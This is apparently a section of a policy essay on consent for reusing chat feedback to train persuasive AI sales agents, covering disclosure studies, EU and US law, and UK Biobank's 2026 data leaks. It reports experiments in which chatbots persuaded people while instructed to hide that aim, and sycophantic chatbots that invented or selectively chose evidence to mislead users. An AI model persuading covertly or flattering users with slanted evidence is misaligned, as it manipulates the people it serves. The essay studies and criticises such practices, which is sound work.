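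Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group that received no notice, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot was AI. The label probably made no difference because nearly everyone in both groups could already tell. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which included persuading them and hiding that aim, and its support rose by only 6.3 points. Telling people specifically what the chatbot was instructed to do therefore halved its effect, though 6 points is still a substantial shift.

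However, warning people about persuasion doesn't always reduce its effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told some participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Their belief still fell by about 9 points, not detectably less than among participants who weren't warned. They may have had good reason not to resist, since the AI persuaded people mainly with evidence.

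Warnings can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but they remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

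*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure in an online bookshop where a chatbot promoted sponsored books. When people weren't told the books were sponsored, 61.2% chose one, compared with 55.5% when they saw a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels. The difference was not statistically significant.

Longer explanations may help more. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one group spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose between replies to earn a reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, solicited money for no stated cause, or promoted particular hotels. The final sample was 274 people, and nobody gave real money.

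The role-players had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. If half the comparison group had gone along, about 37% of the role-players would have. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The exercise also raised participants' scores on a survey of AI literacy, but the higher scores didn't explain the resistance. The role-players were also less likely to donate to the charity, so the resistance wasn't limited to bad causes. Learning how feedback shapes a model might therefore give contributors some protection, but the lesson took much longer than reading a notice and included examples of manipulation.

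Simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) suggest that even a perfectly logical and well-informed user would remain vulnerable to being misled. Each simulated user began undecided about a question with a right answer, then exchanged up to 100 messages with a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes gave neutral evidence and sometimes chose or invented evidence to support the opinion the user had just expressed. The researchers counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

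Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic ended up this way much less often, but still more often than with a neutral chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, informed users could spot the pattern. A chatbot that stated only true facts could also mislead them by choosing which facts to mention, and this was harder to detect than invented evidence. The simulations concern flattery, not deliberate persuasion, but real people reason less perfectly than the simulated users.

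Notices are therefore unreliable protection against a persuasive model, but they still let contributors decide whether to help train one.

### If nobody reads the notice

A short notice beside the button is easier to read than a privacy policy, but many people would still click without reading it.

When a contributor doesn't read the notice, the company loses some data if it treats her silence as refusal, but she loses control over her conversation if it treats her silence as agreement. For persuasion training, the company could also follow the notice with a question, such as "What will we reward the sales agent for?", and accept a "yes" only from people who answer correctly.

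People can take in a short notice when the design gives them time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their notice on screen for at least ten seconds and repeated the main point above and below the chat. Afterwards, 97.8% of participants who had seen only the AI label remembered it. These participants were paid and had passed attention checks, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

Not being paid to read gives annotators another reason to skip notices, as Katie, the former Mechanical Turk worker, described. The annotator's notice takes about 24 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so paying for that time at $15 an hour would cost the company 10 cents per person.

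### If disclosure changes the feedback

People behave differently when they know they are training AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them a few dollars. They kept doing so after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything.

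An annotator who knows she is training a sales agent might mark down pushy messages or deliberately choose weak ones. That would make her choices less useful to the company, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because if people change their answers when they learn the purpose, the purpose matters to them. Telling people the purpose might even improve some data, since those who think about what they are teaching an assistant may rate its answers more carefully.

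Showing the user the notice after the conversation she is rating can limit its effect, because it can't change what she has already written, though it might affect her next conversation. A company could measure the effect by telling some annotators the purpose before they start and others immediately after they finish. It would need to tell everyone beforehand that it might withhold the purpose until they finish, and let anyone who then objects withdraw their choices and keep their pay.

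### Debriefing after a persuasion study

Full disclosure would spoil many persuasion studies. A researcher who wants to know how much a covert chatbot changes opinions can't begin by revealing its instructions, because doing so can halve the effect, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed.

Research ethicists have a partial answer, often called authorised deception. Before the study, researchers tell participants that they will hide or misstate part of its purpose and explain it afterwards. Participants don't know what the researchers are hiding, but they know something is hidden and can decline to take part. On Bromwich and Millum's account, this makes authorised deception much less like the refugee collection, where the donor didn't know that the collector was withholding anything.

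Even under this arrangement, researchers should disclose any serious risk and any fact they expect would make many participants refuse. Before the study, an ethics committee can judge what to disclose better than researchers who need the data.

Persuasion training needs even less concealment, because it happens after the conversation. Researchers have to hide the aim for perhaps twenty minutes. They can then disclose all six facts before training begins, so a participant who joined the conversation with incomplete information can still decide about training with full information. The UK persuasion study could have done this in its debriefing.

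The debriefing should also address how the conversation may have affected the participant, by telling her which side the AI was instructed to argue for and correcting any false claims. Ibrahim and colleagues told their participants that the chatbot's approval was part of the experiment, not a judgement of their behaviour. Without that explanation, a participant could have left convinced that an impartial adviser had sided with her in a family quarrel.

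Participants should then get a real chance to decide again. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues let people choose between keeping their book and taking a $1 bonus, then told them which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups where the chatbot had actively promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. Most people stayed with their first choice, perhaps because they liked the book, but a debriefing without a second choice would have left some with a book they no longer wanted.

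After a persuasion study, researchers should ask participants for separate permission to keep their answers and to train a model on their conversations. They should treat no reply as a refusal, because some participants will never see the debriefing. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 32 people finished the conversation but left before the debriefing at the end of the survey. Researchers can try to reach such people through the recruitment website, but should not train on their conversations unless they agree.

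### Minors and people in distress

A clearer notice can't make a child's consent to persuasion training valid. Ibrahim and colleagues note that lawmakers are considering warning labels on chatbots, especially for minors, assuming that the labels help people resist a chatbot's influence. Their results give little reason to think the labels help even adults do so.

Companies should therefore not offer minors the persuasion options, and should leave their conversations out of persuasion training. When a company can't tell whether a user is an adult, it should treat her as a minor for this purpose. Researchers who need to study how AI persuades teenagers should get an ethics committee's approval, a parent's permission, and the teenager's own agreement. Companies should still tell teenagers who rate ordinary answers, in words a 13-year-old can follow, that rating an answer sends the company the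 whole conversation.

Adults in distress can consent, but a chatbot conversation may be a bad time to ask them. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought validation from ChatGPT. Some said it had helped them greatly, while others compared their dependence on it to addiction. Someone in that position may agree to whatever a consent request says just to get back to the conversation.

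The company should ask her later, and leave the conversation out of persuasion training unless she agrees then, even if she already agreed to such training in general. Alzughbi and colleagues' survey gives some support for asking separately about sensitive conversations. When researchers would use conversations about medical advice to improve a model's accuracy, people trusted the researchers more if opting in was possible. The later request should identify the conversation only by its date, so that she can refuse without rereading it.

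A company would have good reason to exclude conversations in which a frightened or lonely person changes her mind, even if she agreed to their reuse. Training on them could teach a sales agent how to persuade other people in the same state.

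## Laws that already limit this reuse

European law gives companies several reasons to ask for consent before training a sales agent on old feedback. US law restricts companies less, though it can punish them for breaking promises. Lawmakers wrote few of these rules with persuasion training in mind, so courts may interpret them differently when applying them to feedback data.

### Purpose limits in the GDPR

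The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. This includes a conversation stored with a user's account and the thumbs-up attached to it. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

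A company also needs a legal ground for using the data. Consent is one of the six grounds listed in Article 6, and it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company whose users agreed to let it use their data to "improve our services" would struggle to show that they had specifically agreed to its use in training a sales agent. The regulation's preamble also rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes, so a default setting that a user never touched is not consent.

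The GDPR gives scientific researchers more freedom to reuse data. Because researchers often can't identify every purpose when they collect data, Recital 33, part of the preamble, lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research meets recognised ethical standards. Article 5(1)(b) also treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards.

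European regulators accept broad consent less readily than this wording suggests. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* (Indrakusuma, Kalkman and colleagues, 2020) compares the regulation with the regulators' guidelines. The guidelines treat a general description of the purpose as an exception, and suggest that researchers get further consent before each later stage. A European network of biobanks objected that repeated requests would tire participants and bias the sample.

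On either reading, a research institute has a reasonable case that it is doing scientific research if it asks to study how AI changes opinions and keeps its persuasive model inside the study. A phone company that wants to sell more contracts could hardly make the same claim about training a model to do so.

### From a thumbs-up to a sales agent

Suppose a chatbot company collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with the rated conversations, to improve the chatbot's answers. A year later, the company relabels the conversations by whether the user decided to buy something and wants to train a sales agent on them.

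If the company originally relied on people's consent, it must ask them again before using their feedback for sales. If it relied on another legal ground, such as its own legitimate interests, it must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors to consider.

| Factor | The ratings and the sales agent |
|---|---|
| Any link between the two purposes | Weak. Both involve training a model, but one rewards answers that users like and the other rewards purchases. |
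| The context of collection, including the relationship between the person and the company | The user was commenting on an answer from an assistant she relied on for help. |
| The nature of the data | Whole conversations, which may mention debts, illness or politics. |
| Possible consequences for the people concerned | The agent may sell them things they don't need. |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes | These protect privacy but leave the persuasive value of the conversations intact. |

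The company's best argument is again that one person's conversation makes almost no difference. This helps the company somewhat here, because the test includes consequences for the people whose data it uses. But the weak link and the context would still count against the company. The sales agent would probably fail the test, so the company would need fresh consent.

Using the same ratings to train the next version of the assistant to give clearer answers would be more likely to pass the compatibility test, because that use is closely linked to the original purpose and users would expect it. Even when a new purpose passes, Article 13(3) requires the company to tell people about it before the reuse starts.

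Regulators have given little guidance on how the compatibility test applies to AI. National data protection authorities work together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) notes that the test may matter for AI models but leaves the analysis to the national authorities.

The rules are stricter for data that reveals political opinions, such as how the woman who discussed the road charge meant to vote. The GDPR protects this data as a special category, like health data, and prohibits companies from using it without explicit consent unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate it, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Almost any collection of conversations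 about voting would contain many sensitive items.

### Legitimate interest as an alternative to consent

AI developers often rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. The EDPB describes three steps, and a company must pass all of them.

A company must first have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, but it excludes speculative interests. A company therefore can't justify keeping conversations on the grounds that it may one day find a use for them.

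The company must then show that it needs the data. Using personal data isn't necessary if the company could achieve the same purpose just as effectively without them. This could become important if models trained with simulated listeners turn out to persuade real people, because a company with a good simulation would have less reason to use its customers' conversations.

Finally, the company must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, including what they could reasonably expect, which matters a great deal. The EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean that users could expect it. It also cites the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in the German competition case against Facebook. The court didn't rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when the processing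 was so extensive and users couldn't reasonably expect it. The same doubt applies to a vague promise of better services.

Authorities may also consider whether the developer has taken steps to prevent misuse of its model, including for manipulation. A developer can strengthen its legal position by offering an unconditional opt-out at the start, or by giving people time to object after it collects the data and before it trains on them. If it breaks the rules, an authority can fine it or order it to erase the data or, in serious cases, the model itself.

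### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

The EU may soon make legitimate interest easier to use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One new article would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI.

National governments at first opposed the article, and a draft of 15 April 2026 rejected it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that the EU's data protection bodies had also called it unnecessary in February. But the governments' common position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), includes a version of the article, now numbered 88bis.

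The amendments are not yet law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate. Ströbele Romero (2026) noted in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

People disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), many developers already rely on legitimate interest, and they would still have to weigh it against people's rights. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would in practice presume that the company's interest outweighs those rights, even for chats people wrote decades ago. noyb also points out that the article's safeguards already apply without it.

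One of those safeguards is the right to object under Article 21. This right is limited because a person must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can keep using the data if it shows compelling grounds. The Commission's original proposal would have let people object unconditionally.

Purpose limitation is separate from the legal ground, so a company with a valid ground for AI training would still seem to need a compatible purpose. The Council's text also allows sensitive data in AI training only if they remain there incidentally, and not if the company collected them deliberately. A company that gathered conversations about elections to train a model for political persuasion couldn't easily meet that condition.

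### Europe's rules on manipulation

The EU's AI Act limits what a persuasive system may do, whatever data the developer trained it on. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related provision covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or difficult social or economic situation.

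Much adverse use would fall outside this ban. The phone company's agent openly sells people insurance they don't need, so it deceives nobody, and the cost of a duplicate policy may not amount to significant harm. The Act's preamble also accepts common advertising practices that comply with other laws. The companion app that keeps a lonely user awake is a harder case. One lost hour is probably too little harm, but months of dependence might be enough, and according to the preamble, the company need not have intended the harm.

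The ban can still affect training indirectly. The EDPB lists the ban among the laws that may make a company's interest unlawful, so a developer couldn't rely on legitimate interest to build a system that the Act forbids. The data protection amendments wouldn't change this. The omnibus's changes to the AI Act, in force since July 2026, delayed some duties. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, they also extended restrictions on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes.

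The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses persuasion more directly. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Signing is voluntary, and the chapter covers only models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which would leave out the small Llama model from the UK experiments.

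Neither the ban nor the code depends on what contributors agreed to, so the same systems are banned or permitted whether every contributor consented with full knowledge or would have refused.

### Annotators and the Common Rule

In the United States, the Common Rule applies only to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. Most AI companies can train products without doing either. Their work may also not count as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The rule may still apply to a university that helps one of these companies train a persuasive model.

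Even at a university, an annotator may not count as a human subject. The rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) argues that this wording excludes much annotation. A worker who labels the verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence. If a researcher labelled the verbs herself, nobody would think she was experimenting on herself, and the task is the same when she pays someone else to do it. If everyone who supplied information counted, every member of a research team would be a human subject.

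Shmueli and colleagues disagree and argue that all such workers are human subjects. Some university ethics committees ask only whether researchers interacted with people and plan to publish. Of 703 papers on language technology published between 2015 and 2020 that used crowdworkers, only 14 described an ethics committee's review or exemption.

Kaushik and colleagues have the better argument when annotators label verbs, but their argument is weaker when annotators judge persuasion. An annotator who judges which of two sales messages contains more factual claims provides information about the messages, but one who reports which message made her want to buy also provides information about herself. A researcher who recorded her own changes of mind for the same purpose would be experimenting on herself. By this reasoning, participants in before-and-after opinion studies are clearly human subjects,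 while annotators may or may not be, depending on what they are asked.

Researchers can also avoid review by dividing the work. One team collects data from workers and releases it with coded identities, without analysing anything about the workers themselves. A second team, which never interacts with the workers, then studies them using that data. Kaushik and colleagues describe real datasets that were handled this way, including one that a later project used to train models to recognise which worker had written a text. Review may not be required for either team's work, even though it would be required for a single study that did both. In persuasion research, one team could collect conversations to measure helpfulness, and a second could use them to study what changed people's minds.

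The researchers would close part of this loophole by extending the rule to anyone who "releases" such information. They also want committees to review related projects together, since one team can split its own work without releasing anything. Neither change would apply to companies the Common Rule doesn't cover. Kaushik and colleagues think employment law should protect annotators who aren't human subjects, but rules on pay and safety don't normally let workers decide what their ratings will be used to train.

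### Consumer protection in the United States

Companies outside the Common Rule are still subject to the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned developers against quietly rewriting their terms to get training data. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) reports that, in the agency's view, a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The FTC cited its case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had changed its privacy policy to share customers' data without notifying them or getting their consent.

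The FTC can also order a company to delete models built with misused data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition and about deleting their photos. In 2023 the agency required Ring, a maker of home security cameras, to delete models derived from videos that its staff had wrongly reviewed. A similar order against a developer of sales agents would require it to delete both the conversations and the reward model trained on them.

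These powers work best against broken promises. They would apply to a company that trained on chats after promising never to, but would be harder to use against one that promised only to "improve our services." Under the FTC's long-standing policy, an omission can also be deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable people and affect their choices. This test is similar to the earlier argument about material facts, and the agency could apply it to a company that hid its plans for a sales agent. However, the FTC's warning was a blog post, which doesn't create a binding rule for AI training.

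The California Consumer Privacy Act comes closer to the GDPR. It limits larger businesses to uses of personal information that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes they disclosed, or to compatible ones. Under the state's regulations, a purpose must match what consumers would reasonably expect, given factors such as their relationship with the business and how clearly it explained the use. For any other purpose, the business needs consent, and accepting broad terms of use doesn't count. The law has also covered employees and contractors since 2023, so it can protect an annotator in California. But people generally can't sue over a forbidden use and must rely on the state to act.

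Some newer state laws mention AI training specifically. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. A 2025 Connecticut law requires companies to disclose in their privacy notices, from July 2026, whether they use personal data to train large language models. Neither law requires a company to explain what it rewards the model for, so a company training a sales agent could comply with Connecticut's law by making the same disclosure as one training a tutor. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots goes further, restricting companies from using what people type to target advertising at them.

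### Data and people the laws miss

Privacy laws generally stop applying once nobody can identify the person behind the data. This leaves a large gap for persuasion training, which doesn't need names. Long conversations are difficult to anonymise properly because people mention their jobs, families and towns, but a developer that succeeds can use them to train models for sales or politics without asking anyone.

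Trained models raise the same problem. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting contributors' personal data from it, through attacks or ordinary queries, is insignificant. The GDPR doesn't apply to running a model that meets this test, even if the developer broke the law in training it, though an authority could still penalise the training. A reward model may meet the test more easily than a chatbot because it returns a number instead of text, so it can't repeat what a contributor wrote. An attacker might still be able to work out whether a particular conversation was in its training data. If a reward model met the test, a sales company could use it to choose replies without the GDPR restricting that use on contributors' behalf. The FTC's deletion orders are better suited to this problem because they can cover a model built with wrongly obtained data even if nobody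 could recover the data from it.

Sales of data between companies create another gap, and the Council's omnibus position could widen it. KIberblick describes a new Article 25a under which coded data would not count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people in it. A chatbot company could then remove the names from its users' conversations and sell the conversations to a phone company. The sale would still have to comply with the GDPR, but the GDPR would largely not apply when the buyer trained on the conversations. It would still apply to a contractor working on the chatbot company's behalf.

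Many annotators also live outside Europe and the United States. The GDPR can protect people elsewhere if the company using their data is established in the EU, but a US company that hires annotators in Kenya through a vendor may fall outside it. Kenya has had a data protection law since 2019, and the Philippines since 2012, so workers there have some rights. But to challenge the use of her feedback in persuasion training, an annotator would have to pursue a foreign company whose name the vendor may never have told her.

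## How several AI companies could follow the same consent rules

A company can choose to ask for consent before reusing feedback even where the law doesn't require it, but it has less reason to ask if its rivals don't.

Suppose two companies each collect 10 million conversations a year. The first asks before training, and contributors agree for 20% of the conversations, so it can use 2 million. The second trains by default. If contributors opt out for 7% of the conversations, matching the share of users who had opted out in the survey cited by Tao and colleagues, it can use 9.3 million. The first company could be at a serious disadvantage in general training. Anthropic's 2025 move from opt-in to training by default is consistent with this competitive pressure, but the change alone doesn't show why the company made it.

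The shortage of data matters less for persuasion training. The UK researchers trained their reward model on only 56,283 conversations. A company with 10 million conversations could match that if contributors gave permission for fewer than 1% of them. The company is probably more worried that if it tells people it wants to train a sales agent, some may leave for a rival that is doing the same thing quietly. A common rule would remove the rival's advantage.

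### What the largest developers have promised

The leading developers already publish rules on persuasion, but the rules differ. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It said it would handle the risk through its rules on how models behave and how customers use them, including limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

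Anthropic acknowledged in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that highly persuasive models could be risky, but considered the ability too poorly understood to make a commitment about it. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. All three companies have also signed the EU's code of practice, which covers harmful manipulation.

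These commitments cover what a model can do, how it behaves and what customers may use it for, but not where the data comes from. A developer could keep all of them and still use a reward model trained on conversations from people who had never heard of persuasion training.

### Suppliers that several companies share

Companies that won't agree on a rule may still buy from the same suppliers. A vendor that sells ratings to several developers could require every customer to state what the ratings will train before it accepts an order, and could then show that statement to its annotators. Arena is in a similar position because the makers of both models in a comparison can receive the same vote. It could supply conversations on condition that developers get separate permission before using them for persuasion training. Prolific, which recruited participants for the UK persuasion study, could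 ask researchers to disclose any planned training before it lists their study.

Annotation vendors have limited power over AI developers because developers can switch vendors. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, and Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to take its work elsewhere. Google's reported concern was that a rival now owned part of its vendor, but a developer that disliked a consent rule could leave just as quickly. The main vendors would therefore need to adopt the rule at about the same time. They would also need advice on competition law, under which an agreement on minimum disclosure is much easier to defend than one on annotators' pay.

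None of these suppliers controls the conversations that an AI company collects through its own chatbot. Shared consent rules would cover those conversations only if the AI companies joined a common system themselves or a regulator required them to.

### Notices and permission records

A common system could start with a shared minimum notice containing the six facts listed earlier. A standards body that includes users and annotators as well as companies could maintain it. Most of the cost would come from testing the wording on contributors and translating it. The main danger is that companies would negotiate wording as vague as "improve our services". Requiring each notice to name the actual reward, such as customers' purchases, would prevent much of this.

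Each company would also keep permission records in a format that the standards body defines, as the Data Use Ontology does for genetic data. The records themselves are small. At 100 bytes each, enough for a random code, a date and a list of yes-or-no answers, records for 50 million contributors would take up

50,000,000 × 100 bytes = 5 gigabytes

which fits on a phone. The expensive part is changing the software that copies, filters and mixes training data, so that each record stays with its conversation.

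Records are most likely to get lost when developers pool datasets. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with recordings of brain activity. Developers combine hospital and research datasets, some of them decades old and collected under tight rules, with recordings from commercial devices. They hide short stretches of each recording and train a model to fill in the gaps, so it learns general patterns without anyone having to choose a medical purpose first. Adapting the model to a new purpose can take very little data. One such model, BrainWave, needed five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease.

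Hanley and colleagues call the governance of these datasets fragmented and unclear. One hospital's patients might have agreed to epilepsy research, another's to any medical research, and the buyers of a headband to product improvement. It is hard to think of a use that all three groups have permitted. But a model trained on all their data contains no list of those terms, and a company that adapts it with five new examples may never learn of them.

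The same could happen if a developer mixed Arena votes, vendors' ratings and its own users' chats. A model trained on pooled data should therefore carry only the permissions that all its sources share. If a dataset comes without consent records, the developer should assume that contributors have refused every optional use.

Permission records can't stop a government from changing the terms. According to medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), the UK health secretary decided to share data from family doctors' records with UK Biobank, even though the data had been collected under a promise that it would be used only for the pandemic. A record of the original promise would at least let patients and reviewers see that the use had changed.

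### A committee to approve persuasion training

Biobanks have access committees that decide who may use their data and for what. According to UK Biobank (2026), an institution must show a record of genuine health research and operate from a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. Applicants explain what research they plan, why it is in the public interest and which data they need. Outside ethicists review applications, and the access committee can refer difficult ones to an ethics committee or a group of participants.

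After approval, the institution signs a non-negotiable contract, reports every year and publishes its findings. UK Biobank compares those findings with the approved plan. These checks are very important because UK Biobank's ethics approval covers each project, so projects don't need their own.

A committee for persuasion training could ask what the developer will reward, who will use the model and on whom, and how contributors agreed. It would handle far fewer applications than a large biobank because ordinary training wouldn't need its approval. If ten companies each proposed ten projects a year, and five members spent six hours on each, the work would take

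10 × 10 × 5 × 6 = 3,000 hours a year

or about two full-time posts. The companies could pay for this through a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the committee's decisions.

The committee might still approve nearly everything, especially if its members hope to work for the companies later. Reserving some seats for contributors chosen by lot and publishing the reasons for each decision would help.

### The 2026 leaks at UK Biobank

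A committee can lose control of data even after approving a careful plan. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was offering participants' data for sale on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the biobank or seemed related to it. Most offered only help with analysis or already public statistics, but three appeared to offer data about individual participants, without their names. One described records of all 500,000 volunteers.

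UK Biobank linked all three listings to projects it had approved. In two cases, the institutions reported that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported data and offered it for sale. The third case was still partly unexplained when UK Biobank's oversight committee reported in June. The committee believes nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on the institutions' accounts and could verify little independently.

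In the first public account, Ian Murray, a government minister, told the House of Commons on 23 April that this was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation", as The Record reported. The committee's later account contradicts him on at least two of the listings. Murray acknowledged that UK Biobank couldn't be entirely sure what data the listings had included, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026).

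UK Biobank's rules already barred researchers from taking individual participants' data off its online platform. But researchers could download the results of their analyses, and UK Biobank didn't check whether those files contained participants' data. It believes the people responsible altered the data before exporting it. It estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system for 2027.

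It also cannot control older copies. About 1,500 institutions could download data before the rules changed in 2024, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted it when their contracts ended.

Other leaks were accidental. Journals often ask researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with it. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) describes one dataset with hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. UK Biobank has sent the code-sharing site GitHub at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

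AI companies could lose control of feedback data in the same ways. An engineer might lend a colleague her login, or save restricted conversations under a file name that the filters miss. Better software would stop only some of this. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister Lord Vallance agreed in the House of Lords that UK Biobank's problem was cultural as well as technical.

UK Biobank banned the institutions it held responsible and, at the government's request, closed the platform to everyone. It notified 28,582 researchers, some of whom complained of missed or threatened deadlines for theses and funded projects. The biobank's announcement of a phased reopening said that only institutions that had completed their training, reports and deletions would get access, and that they could not download data at first (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). In late October the biobank was still waiting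 for official approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's notice for a December meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes a staged reopening.

### Audits and penalties

UK Biobank had systems for detecting exposed data, but they didn't flag the listings. An independent risk expert who advised the oversight committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the anonymous email. A common system for AI companies would therefore need a confidential way for engineers and annotators to report misuse, and audits that don't depend on a company's own assurances.

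An outside auditor could take a random sample of conversations from a persuasion training run and look up the permission for each. If 1% of the conversations lack permission, the probability that a sample of 300 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Checking 300 records might take a few days, but it could miss a company that shows the auditor one dataset and trains on another. To catch this, the auditor could train a reward model on the declared data and check whether it gives roughly the same scores as the one in the product. That would cost more than checking records, but much less than retraining a whole chatbot.

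A biobank can punish misuse by cutting off access because it holds the data. AI companies hold their own chats, so a common system would need other penalties. Developers could sign a contract that obliges them to delete any reward model they trained without permission, along with any chatbot version they trained with it, and to pay a fixed sum. The sum has to allow for breaches that nobody discovers. If a company gains $10 million from a breach and auditors catch one breach in four, the penalty must exceed

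$10 million ÷ 0.25 = $40 million

to remove the expected profit. A company that announced publicly that it had joined would also risk action by the FTC if it broke its promise.

Vendors and Arena could stop supplying a company that broke the rules, but vendors would lose money, and Arena's ranking would be less useful to visitors if it left out a leading developer, so Arena might hesitate. Smaller penalties, such as a month's suspension, are more believable threats.

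Contributors are unlikely to punish a company by leaving. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 participants about the sale listings, and by 22 May only 158, about one in 2,700, had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Some may have stayed because they trusted the biobank's response, and others because they still wanted to support medical research. A company whose users depend on its assistant might lose an even smaller share.

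### Three alternatives to individual permission

All these arrangements rely on asking each contributor. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a representative group decide instead. These "consent assemblies" would work like the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and select 30 to 200 of them to reflect the population. A data protection authority or another neutral body would run the assembly. Members would hear from the companies and independent experts, then accept a purpose, reject it or set conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.

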